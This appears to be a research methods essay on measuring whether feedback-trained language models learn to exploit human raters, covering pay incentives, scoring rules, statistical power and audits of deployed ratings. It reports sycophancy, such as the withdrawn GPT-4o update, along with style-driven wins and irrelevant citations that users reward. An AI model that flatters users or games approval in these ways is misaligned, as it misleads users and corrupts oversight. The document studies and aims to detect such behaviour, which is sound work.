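Researchers can set the longest time limit by timing people who work without one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, timed 16 high-scoring judges in a pilot. Three quarters of their responses took no more than 101 seconds with the first set of arguments, and no more than 195 seconds once they could see the story. The researchers added these figures to get a limit of about five minutes. Comparing this study with the earlier one wouldn't isolate the effect of time, because this study's judges came from a different platform and had passed a stricter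 selection.

The analysis should compare raters by the time limit they were assigned, not by the time they chose to spend. People tend to spend longer on answers they find difficult, so the slowest judgements can be the least accurate even if extra time improves accuracy.

### Pay that shortens the work

Payment per answer can act as a hidden time limit. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question and $0.40 more for a correct answer. They calculated that someone who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour. At the same accuracy, someone who took 60 seconds would earn $24.60, more than the $22 the slower person would earn with perfect accuracy. So as long as there were enough questions left to answer, no gain in accuracy could make up for the earnings lost by taking the extra 30 seconds.

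The same incentive could spoil an experiment with random time limits. If raters with 30 minutes earn the same per answer as raters with three, many will ignore the extra time, and the gap between the models will seem to persist. Hourly pay avoids this, though it gives raters no financial reason to be accurate. Researchers can add an accuracy bonus and check that raters assigned to longer limits use more time.

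### Scoring rules and stated confidence

Bonuses can also change what raters report. Under a proper scoring rule, people earn the most on average by stating the confidence they actually have. For example, researchers could pay:

$4 × (1 − (1 − q)²)

Here q is the probability that the rater assigned to the correct verdict. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that a program is correct. If the rater states 70%, the payment is $3.64 when the program is correct and $2.04 when it is wrong, for an average of $3.16. Stating any other number gives a lower average.

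Wen and colleagues used a different bonus for programming, which paid $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" earned $2. The table gives the average earnings of a rater who is 70% sure.

| Stated confidence | Proper rule above | Wen and colleagues' bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unsure) | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $3.15 | $3.40 |
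| 100% | $2.80 | $6.60 |

Under Wen and colleagues' pay scheme, claiming certainty always gave raters the highest expected pay. A rater who had no idea could expect $5 for picking a side at 100% confidence, but only $2 for answering 50%. The researchers say they wanted to discourage answers of 50%, that the scheme isn't a proper scoring rule, and that readers shouldn't treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. Raters often chose 75% anyway, so they weren't simply maximising their pay.

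The distortion matters less for a simple verdict, because a rater who leans towards "correct" will accept the answer under either scheme. But if raters who would otherwise say "unsure" about 20 of 100 wrong answers guess evenly instead, they accept ten more, which adds ten percentage points to the false positive rate. This also biases the before-and-after comparison if one model leaves raters unsure more often than the other. Inflated confidence makes it harder to measure discrimination at several cut-offs, since most ratings end up at the two extremes.

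Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study shows how much a bonus can matter. Their judges chose between two answers on a seven-point scale, with abstaining as the midpoint. At first, abstaining paid best for anyone less than about 60% sure. The judges abstained less than the researchers had expected, and some said they didn't like to seem indecisive. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid best below about 75%, and reassured judges that they wouldn't lose the work for abstaining often.

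After the new bonuses were introduced, initial abstentions among judges who saw an argument for each answer rose from 6.8% to 26.1%. Wrong choices fell from 20.4% to 13.3%, and correct choices fell from 72.8% to 60.6%. Practice may explain part of the change, since the new bonuses came later. But a researcher who counted only wrong choices would have recorded about a third fewer, even though the arguments had not changed.

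Pang and colleagues paid their untimed readers extra when an answer matched the majority's, which is reasonable if most careful readers get the answer right. In a study of exploitation, the same bonus would reward raters for accepting any wrong answer that persuades the majority. A commercial accuracy target could have this effect too if the company measures accuracy by agreement.

### Tools, skipped tasks and fatigue

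Tools change which errors a rater can catch. With a calculator, a rater would find the division error in Kirchner and colleagues' paint problem in seconds. Their instructions prohibited calculators, so the results are weak evidence about raters who have one. Wen and colleagues let raters run programs but disabled copying to stop them from asking ChatGPT for the verdict. Researchers can assign tools at random, as they can time limits. For example, they could compare raters with no tools, raters with search and a calculator, and raters who also have an AI critic.

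A study should also present an AI critic's comments the way the company's own tool does, because a reviewer who starts with a blank form might notice different problems. McAleese and colleagues put the critic's comments in the form before the reviewer started. Reviewers often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own.

Commercial raters may also be able to skip a task. According to Android Authority, Google used to tell raters of Gemini's answers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. The reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study could also decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

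Requiring raters to judge every answer can raise the false positive rate. Suppose raters would skip 40 of 100 wrong answers and accept 15 of the other 60, a rate of 25%. If they have to judge all 100 and guess on those 40, they accept about 20 more, which raises the rate to about 35%. A study that allows skipping should report how often raters skipped each model's answers, because a fluent explanation may persuade people that they understand enough to judge.

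Long shifts are harder to reproduce. Kirchner and colleagues set their four-hour cap to reduce fatigue and learning. Katya's second Mercor project, rating chatbot conversations, began with an onboarding call on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. Practice can offset fatigue, at least at first. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, raters' accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, though they learned after each question whether they had been right. Random ordering keeps practice and fatigue from favouring one model. To learn whether tired raters are easier to exploit, researchers would also have to compare the gap between models early and late in a realistic shift.

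### Simulated raters

Language models and simple programs can imitate raters at much lower cost, so they are useful for pilots and for training runs that need many thousands of ratings. For example, Wen and colleagues' two-test rule for judging programs agreed with individual raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

However, high overall agreement with people is a weak guarantee that a simulated rater will keep matching them during training. Suppose the simulation matches people on 95 of 100 answers, and the other five all contain invented quotations, which people look up and the simulation doesn't. A model trained against the simulation can earn reward by inventing more quotations, so agreement will fall as training proceeds. Researchers therefore need to compare the simulation with people on answers from before and after training, and separately on wrong answers. They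 shouldn't use the same simulation to supply the reward and to judge the result.

Working conditions are also difficult to simulate. A three-minute limit does not constrain a program that reads a story in seconds. Researchers can imitate time pressure by hiding part of the story or allowing only two tests, but they then have to show that hurried people miss the same things.

### Users who rate their own conversations

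Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers to their own and may know things about their situation that no annotator could. Users may also want a particular answer to be true. Most users earn nothing for rating carefully, and Wen and colleagues suggest that people who give feedback on public comparison sites may spend only about a minute on it.

Many of the conversations that Katya rated appeared to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A fluent annotator would notice if the chatbot taught incorrect grammar, but the learner might not. However, the annotator can only guess whether an explanation made sense to the learner. Training on learners' ratings could therefore leave grammatical errors unpenalised, while training on annotators' ratings could do the same for explanations that beginners can't follow.

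A result for annotators can overstate or understate how easily users are misled. Researchers can test this by recruiting people who have a real task of their own and randomly assigning each to the model from before or after training. The participants rate their own conversations, paid annotators rate the same conversations, and experts supply the gold labels. If training raises the false positive rate for only one group, that group's ratings have a weakness that the other group's don't share.

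## Sample size and statistical analysis

A study can have suitable raters and realistic working conditions and still be too small to detect exploitation. Whether it is large enough depends on the number of raters as well as the number of verdicts, because ten verdicts from one rater usually carry less information than one verdict from each of ten raters.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

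Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real difference that the study would find with that probability. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to choose the sample size in advance, based on the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

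Suppose researchers want 80% power to detect a rise in the false positive rate from p₁ to p₂, with the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If all verdicts are independent, they need this many wrong answers from each model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise from 30% to 48%, close to the one that Wen and colleagues found for programming, requires about 111 wrong answers per model. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% requires about 1,370.

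Right answers contribute nothing to the false positive rate, so an accurate model needs many more questions.

| Share of answers that are right | Questions to detect 30% → 48% | Questions to detect 30% → 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 222 | 2,740 |
| 80% | 555 | 6,850 |
| 95% | 2,220 | 27,400 |

The matched subset is smaller still. If both checkpoints are right 80% of the time and share only half their errors, the subset contains 10% of the questions, and the study needs 1,110 questions instead of 555. When an answer key or test suite makes gold labels easy to get, researchers can label thousands of answers first and then show raters a sample with enough wrong ones. The sample still needs to include right answers, or raters may learn to reject everything.

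### Small studies and exaggerated effects

Human evaluations of language models have long been too small to find modest effects. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, people judged 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In simulations with typical variation among raters and items, a study with 100 items and three raters needed a difference of at least about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 to reach 80% power.

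Practice has changed little. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu et al., 2026) surveys 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by models. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size, and about 9% reported any statistical measures. The median study had 170 items and three raters. An earlier survey, cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), found a median of 100 items, but it covered different kinds of papers.

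If raters judged 170 answers from each of two models that are right half the time, the study would have 85 wrong answers per model. With a baseline false positive rate of 30%, the minimum detectable effect would be about 21 percentage points. If the models were right 90% of the time, the study would have only 17 wrong answers per model, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 43 points.

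A small study can also exaggerate the effects it finds. If training raises the false positive rate from 30% to 35%, researchers with 100 wrong answers per model would find a significant rise only about 11% of the time. The estimated rise must be at least 13 points to be significant, so random error would make every significant rise they reported more than twice the true size. Card and colleagues warn that such exaggerations accumulate in the literature if journals publish mainly significant results.

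### Several verdicts from the same rater

The formula assumes independent verdicts, but a lenient rater tends to accept many answers and a strict one to reject many. Statisticians call this clustering. If each rater judges m answers from one model, and verdicts by the same rater correlate at ρ, researchers have to multiply the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, so the number of wrong answers needed rises from 111 to about 378. Having each rater judge more answers helps little. At this correlation, 25 verdicts from one rater are worth about 7 independent ones, 100 are worth about 9, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 10. The money is usually better spent on recruiting more raters.

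Having every rater judge both models removes much of the problem. A lenient rater then accepts more answers from each model, and the leniency cancels when researchers subtract one acceptance rate from the other. How much cancels depends on the correlation ρ′ between a rater's verdicts on one model and the same rater's verdicts on the other. If each rater judges m wrong answers from each model, the multiplier becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′.

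| Who judges the answers | Multiplier | Wrong answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate raters for each model | 3.4 | 378 |
| Same raters, leniency partly carries over (ρ′ = 0.05) | 2.15 | 239 |
| Same raters, leniency fully carries over (ρ′ = 0.1) | 0.9 | 100 |

The assumption of full carry-over is optimistic, because training may mislead some raters far more than others. The last row would also need only four raters, too few to estimate how much raters differ.

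### Raters and questions as random samples

Researchers rarely care only about the raters they hired and the questions they chose. They want to know what would happen with other raters and other questions of the same kind. A mixed-effects model treats both as random samples from larger populations. For the wrong answers, it might take this form:

log-odds of acceptance = b₀ + b₁T + (r₀ + r₁T) + (q₀ + q₁T)

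T is 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it, and b₁ is the effect of training for a typical rater and question. Each rater has a general leniency, r₀, and a personal response to the trained model, r₁. Each question has the corresponding terms q₀ and q₁. The analysis estimates how much these terms vary and widens the uncertainty around b₁ accordingly.

Analyses that ignore which rater gave each rating make results look too certain. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran simulations with data from 123 people who had all rated the same 350 conversations for safety. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored the raters and 0.045 when it accounted for them. On a set of online comments that groups of raters had judged in batches of 20, accounting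 for raters raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Ignoring variation between questions causes the same kind of error. Suppose 200 people judge answers to the same ten questions, and the effect of training varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average effect then has a standard error of at least 20/√10, or 6.3 points, however many people take part. An analysis that ignores this variation would give a much smaller standard error, which would apply only to those ten questions.

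Questions can also be clustered, as when several are about the same story. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for shared passages. A study that uses several questions from each QuALITY story needs the same correction.

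A study may aim to measure performance on a fixed set of questions or on a wider population of similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes these aims. According to Executive Gov's summary, the report calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". The uncertainty is different for each, so a study should state which it reports.

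Mixed models need enough repetition to separate the effects of raters from those of questions. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each of the 192 participants answered only four questions from a pool of 192. Some of the planned models failed to converge, and the researchers also reported simpler versions. In their second study, with 48 questions per person, questions varied much more than participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale). When questions vary this much more than participants, adding participants does little to show how people would do on new questions.

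No simple formula covers all these sources of variation, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Researchers specify the effect they expect and how much raters and questions vary, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and count how often the planned analysis detects the effect. They can estimate the variation from a pilot with human raters, but simulated raters may understate it because language models often give less varied responses than people do. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes a case in which this reduced variation made a sample look adequate when it was far too small.

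### Ten raters and a p-value of 0.049

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues calculated the change in each of the ten raters' error rates and tested whether the average change differed from zero. The p-value was 0.049. If the average change per rater matched the overall rise of 14.4 percentage points, this gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from just above zero to about 29 points.

A cruder test gives somewhat stronger evidence. If training had no effect, each rater would be equally likely to do better or worse, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. This test ignores the size of each change, so one rater with an unusual result can't affect it much.

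The published test doesn't model the questions as a random sample, but random assignment limits this problem. Each rater saw a different selection of questions, so differences in difficulty already add to the differences between raters. The small number of raters is a greater weakness. With 20 raters and the same average change and spread, the p-value would have been about 0.005.

The test also measures rater error in both directions rather than the false positive rate alone. The false positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points, based on about 100 wrong answers per model. If verdicts were independent, this rise would be 2.7 times its standard error. If verdicts from the same rater correlate at 0.1, the ratio is between 2.0 and 2.9, depending on how much a rater's leniency carries over between the models. With ten raters, the ratio must exceed about 2.3 to be significant. The programming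 result is therefore suggestive, and a replication should add raters before adding questions.

### Pairing answers to the same question

Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the required sample, because some questions are harder than others for both. Miller gives this formula for the number of questions:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and the two z-values are the 1.96 and 0.84 given earlier. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's repeated scores on the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of scores collected per question for each model. The term ω² is smaller when the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

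In Miller's example, where ω² is 1/9 and the other variances are zero, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The formula is sound, but ω² should be 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to 727. Miller derives ω² by assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5 between models, and those assumptions give 1/12, not 1/9.

Comparing both models on the same questions also reduces the sample needed to analyze raters' verdicts on the matched subset. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 30% to 48%, and verdicts on the two models' wrong answers to the same question correlate at 0.3. The correlation lowers the variance of the difference from 0.46 to 0.32, so the study needs 78 questions instead of 111. Researchers still have to account for several verdicts coming from the same rater.

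### More questions or more ratings of each answer

With a fixed number of verdicts, researchers can collect one for each of many answers or several for each of a few. Under Miller's formula, using many answers is better when the outcome is a simple average, such as the false positive rate, because extra ratings of an answer reduce only the σ² terms, while extra questions reduce the whole expression. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same in practice, with more stable rankings of systems when raters judged n documents once than when they judged half as many twice.

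Other measures favour the opposite split. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated two models that predict how people would rate a text, one of them slightly worse than the other. They scored the models in several ways:

- Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's ratings and people's ratings of the same item. Noise in each item's average rating adds to this distance, so more ratings per item helped most. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings of each.
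- "Wins" counts the items on which one model comes closer to people's ratings than the other. A little noise seldom changes the winner, so more items helped most.

Even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many measures. Homan and colleagues treated ratings of different items as independent, so real studies may need more.

Cost can change the best split between more answers and more ratings per answer, even for the false positive rate. If finding and labelling a wrong answer costs c times as much as one rating, the most efficient number of ratings per answer is √(c × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²). For example, it is four when c is 8 and the variance ratio is 2. The cost of finding a wrong answer includes checking the right ones too, so rating each error several times makes more sense when the model is accurate or when expensive experts supply the gold labels.

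A language model can also reduce the number of human verdicts needed. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends prediction-powered inference, in which a language model judges every answer and people judge a random subset. Researchers then correct the language model's overall average by the average difference between the two on that subset. At best, the method reduces the human verdicts needed by a share equal to the squared correlation between the language model and people. Arawjo considers it worthwhile when that figure is at least 0.4. In a study of exploitation, researchers need a separate correction for each checkpoint, because training may change which errors fool people but not the language model.

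Skipping the correction is risky even when agreement between people and the language model is high. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement for numerical scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect".

### Preregistration and multiple outcomes

Researchers studying exploitation can arrive at a positive finding in many ways, such as changing the confidence level that counts as acceptance, excluding different raters, or emphasising whichever measure rose. Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the results. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends including the prompts, the model version, its sampling settings, and the limits of the intended claims. For a before-and-after comparison, the plan should also specify the main outcome,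 the acceptance threshold, the rule for forming the matched subset, the exclusions, and when data collection will stop.

Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 34%. Recchia and colleagues cut their preregistered hypotheses from eight in their first study to three in their second, partly to reduce this risk. A study of exploitation could make the false positive rate on the matched subset its main outcome and treat other outcomes as supporting evidence.

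Researchers who need several main outcomes can adjust the significance threshold. The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. The three p-values that Wen and colleagues report (0.003, 0.003 and 0.049) all pass Holm's method, but the programming result fails Bonferroni's. Because the choice of method can determine whether a result is significant, it matters that researchers make it in advance.

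Preregistration also preserves the original prediction. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues predicted that people who consulted the model would be more accurate than the model alone. They calculated that 192 participants would give 85% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which turned out to be about 4 percentage points. The standard formula gives about 79% power for a two-sided test and 87% for a one-sided test, so they may have planned a one-sided test. People who consulted the model scored about 4 points below the model alone (p = 0.007). A one-sided test of the prediction could not have found this difference significant, because it was in the opposite direction.

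### How to read a null result

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that training had no effect. Suppose the false positive rate rises by 4 percentage points in a study with 100 independent verdicts on each model's wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +17 points, so the result is compatible with both no exploitation and a lot of exploitation. To claim that any effect is small, researchers need an interval that excludes every rise large enough to matter.

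The second study by Recchia and colleagues produced a more informative null result. In simulations, 106 participants gave 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points from the checklist. The published means and standard deviations imply an interval for the checklist's effect from about 3 points worse to 1 point better, which rules out a gain of that size.

Comparing p-values between groups can also mislead. In the first study, only the participants who hadn't read the opposing arguments scored significantly below the model. This doesn't show that the arguments helped, because a direct comparison found no significant difference in how much the two groups' accuracy improved (p = 0.43). Similarly, a significant rise in the false positive rate under a short time limit and a non-significant one under a long limit don't show that extra time helped. Researchers have to test the difference between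 the two rises, which usually takes a much larger sample than testing either one.

The method used to calculate confidence intervals matters in small studies. Bootstrapping, a common method, repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result. Based on simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for samples under 15.

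Card and colleagues advise against responding to a null result by calculating the study's power from the observed effect, as some researchers do. This "observed power" only restates the p-value, since it is always about 50% when p = 0.05, whatever the sample size.

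## Auditing feedback from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots hold far more ratings than an experiment could collect. Users click thumbs up or down, visitors to comparison sites vote for one of two answers, paid annotators choose between drafts, and live trials give a new version to some users before everyone gets it. With hundreds of thousands of ratings, the sample is rarely too small, but almost none of the answers have a gold label, and users decide what to ask and whether to rate the reply. Auditing this feedback can reveal weaknesses that a model could exploit, but showing that training taught the model to exploit them requires more evidence.

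### The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, pleasing users even when it should have disagreed with them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had at each stage.

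| Source of evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Live trial | The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone |
| First two days after release | The model's behaviour clearly fell short of the company's standards |

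OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive trial and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The live trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and OpenAI's live trials use the same ratings as one measure of success. A model trained to earn more approval should do well in such a trial even if its answers have only become more flattering. The expert testers came closest to being a held-out panel, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem.

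The episode looks like exploitation, but OpenAI's account includes no ratings or error rates. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It said in an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Without a version that differs only in the thumbs reward, nobody can say how much of the change in behaviour that reward caused. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a release even when trial results are good.

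### Predicting preferences from the features of an answer

Auditors can look for a bias towards agreeable answers by checking which features predict the winner in many pairs of answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' preferences released by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The predicted chance that a person preferred A was:

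1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is a feature's score and each α is its weight. Because the formula includes truthfulness, the weight on agreement shows how agreement predicts the choice between two answers that GPT-4 considered equally truthful. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices that it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also won more often when the other features were equal.

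This analysis controls for correctness only as well as GPT-4 could judge it. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them are often true. If GPT-4 failed to recognise that some of those answers were true, part of the crowdworkers' preference for truth would look like a preference for agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases in which the user was right from cases in which the user was wrong. They used a language model to grade HH-RLHF, votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The model matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

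| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers favoured agreement much more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so some of their overall preference for agreement is probably harmless. Voters in Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, which is more worrying. However, the two kinds of claim differ in subject as well as validity, so validity may not explain the whole contrast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained mostly on valid claims might still learn that agreement in general earns reward, though they didn't train a model to test this.

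Chatbot Arena's own researchers have used a similar method to study style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang start from the usual ranking formula, in which each model has a score for its strength, and add weights for length, headings, bold text and lists. They measure the difference in length as:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

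The difference in length divided by the combined length is only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Length had the largest effect on votes. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Style control accounts for each model's average strength but not for the correctness of each answer, so a long answer might win because it includes reasoning that makes it better. The researchers acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials, which could vary an answer's length while keeping its substance the same.

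In a follow-up, Arena, which runs the site, added emojis and emotional tone to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. One of the models that dropped in the adjusted ranking was an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta had customised this version to optimise for human preference. Part of its high rank seems to have come from style and tone, so the optimisation may have exploited human feedback. But without gold labels, it is impossible to tell from the votes whether people had become more likely to accept the model's wrong answers.

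Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of votes can change which models rank highest. An audit should therefore report the estimated effect of each feature, with its uncertainty, as well as the new ranking.

### Re-grading answers that raters approved

Auditors can also search for errors in the answers that raters liked most. McAleese and colleagues had their critic model, CriticGPT, review a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people checked the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the answers that the first had marked flawless.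 The researchers had trained the critic to review code, but most of the tasks didn't involve any.

The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so it isn't the error rate of all the "flawless" data. If the critic had flagged one answer in four, for example, answers with confirmed problems would make up 6% of the total, the same share second raters found without help. The critique may also have helped reviewers see real problems or persuaded them to accept false ones. To separate these effects, auditors could have people re-grade some flagged answers without the critique, along with a random sample of answers the critic didn't flag.

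McAleese and colleagues were more likely to find a problem when they started with the critiques that their reward model scored highest. This is an efficient way to find errors to correct, but it makes the sample even less representative.

A falling error rate among approved answers doesn't rule out exploitation. As a model becomes more accurate, raters see fewer wrong answers, so they can approve fewer of them overall while approving a larger share of those they see. Auditors therefore need to re-grade rejected answers too, with the same panel procedure and weights as a purpose-built study.

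### Checking whether the signals users reward are real

Users who can't check an answer themselves may rely on signs that someone else could check it, such as citations, quotations or a statement that a program passed its tests. Auditors can check whether these signs are genuine and then compare how users respond to those that are and those that aren't.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) applied this idea to citations. Its website showed users answers from two anonymous models with web search and let them vote for the better one. Over seven weeks, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and recorded whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

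Users favoured answers with more supporting citations, which had a weight of 0.29 in the ranking formula. Irrelevant citations had almost the same weight, 0.27. On the researchers' scale, a one-unit lead in either kind of citation raises an otherwise equal answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradictory citations had no significant effect. Users may have disregarded them, or 800 conversations may have been too few to detect an effect.

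The result suggests that many users respond to the presence of a citation without checking its content, but Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also be better in ways the formula doesn't include, and a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true.

Users can also have good reasons for their preferences that are hard to see in the totals. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. When Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers, they found that the cited articles were often too broad for the question, or that the user had needed more recent information. From the totals alone, users might have seemed to prefer less reliable sources. Three experts who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, excluding ties, which is well above chance but far from complete agreement.

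To test for exploitation with this method, auditors would give the same prompts to the model before and after it was trained on votes, then check the citations in its answers. If the share of irrelevant citations rose from, say, 20% to 40% and users' approval rose too, the model would have learned to produce irrelevant citations that users reward without checking. Auditors would still need gold labels to find out whether users also accepted more false claims.

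### Comparing ratings with later regret

Most users rate an answer before they know how well its advice works. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o problem, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The shopping experiment described earlier showed how much ratings can change when people learn the outcome. Auditors of a deployed system can look for signs of harm or regret and compare them with the user's rating.

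Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this with more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone less in control of their own life:

- The model might distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user might hand over a moral judgement, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
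- The user might hand over a personal decision or action, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

A language model rated the severity of each risk on a four-level scale. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

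When the conversation contained signs that the harm had occurred, the share of thumbs up was still above average for users who had adopted a false belief, but well below average for users who had made judgements or taken actions that went against their own values. The evidence for the second kind of harm often included users expressing regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" after sending a message the AI wrote. Users who had come to believe something false mostly didn't realise it, so they had no reason to give a bad rating, which makes this the kind of harm that ratings are least likely to reveal.

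Each rating in these data covers a whole conversation, so auditors can't tell which reply the user liked. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted the advice but didn't say so in the same conversation. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of consenting users, a week or a month later, whether they had acted on the advice and how it turned out.

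### Raters under strain

Paid annotators' preferences may depend on their emotional state as well as on the answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who work under prolonged stress, or who have just labelled disturbing material, may prefer different answers. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more judgements wouldn't cancel the shift.

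Suppose in 45% of comparisons, rested annotators prefer a soothing answer to one that corrects the user, and strained annotators do in 65%. If 40% of the judgements come from strained annotators, the soothing answer wins 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 65%, or 53% of comparisons. A reward model trained on these judgements will score the soothing answer higher, although rested annotators choose the correction more often.

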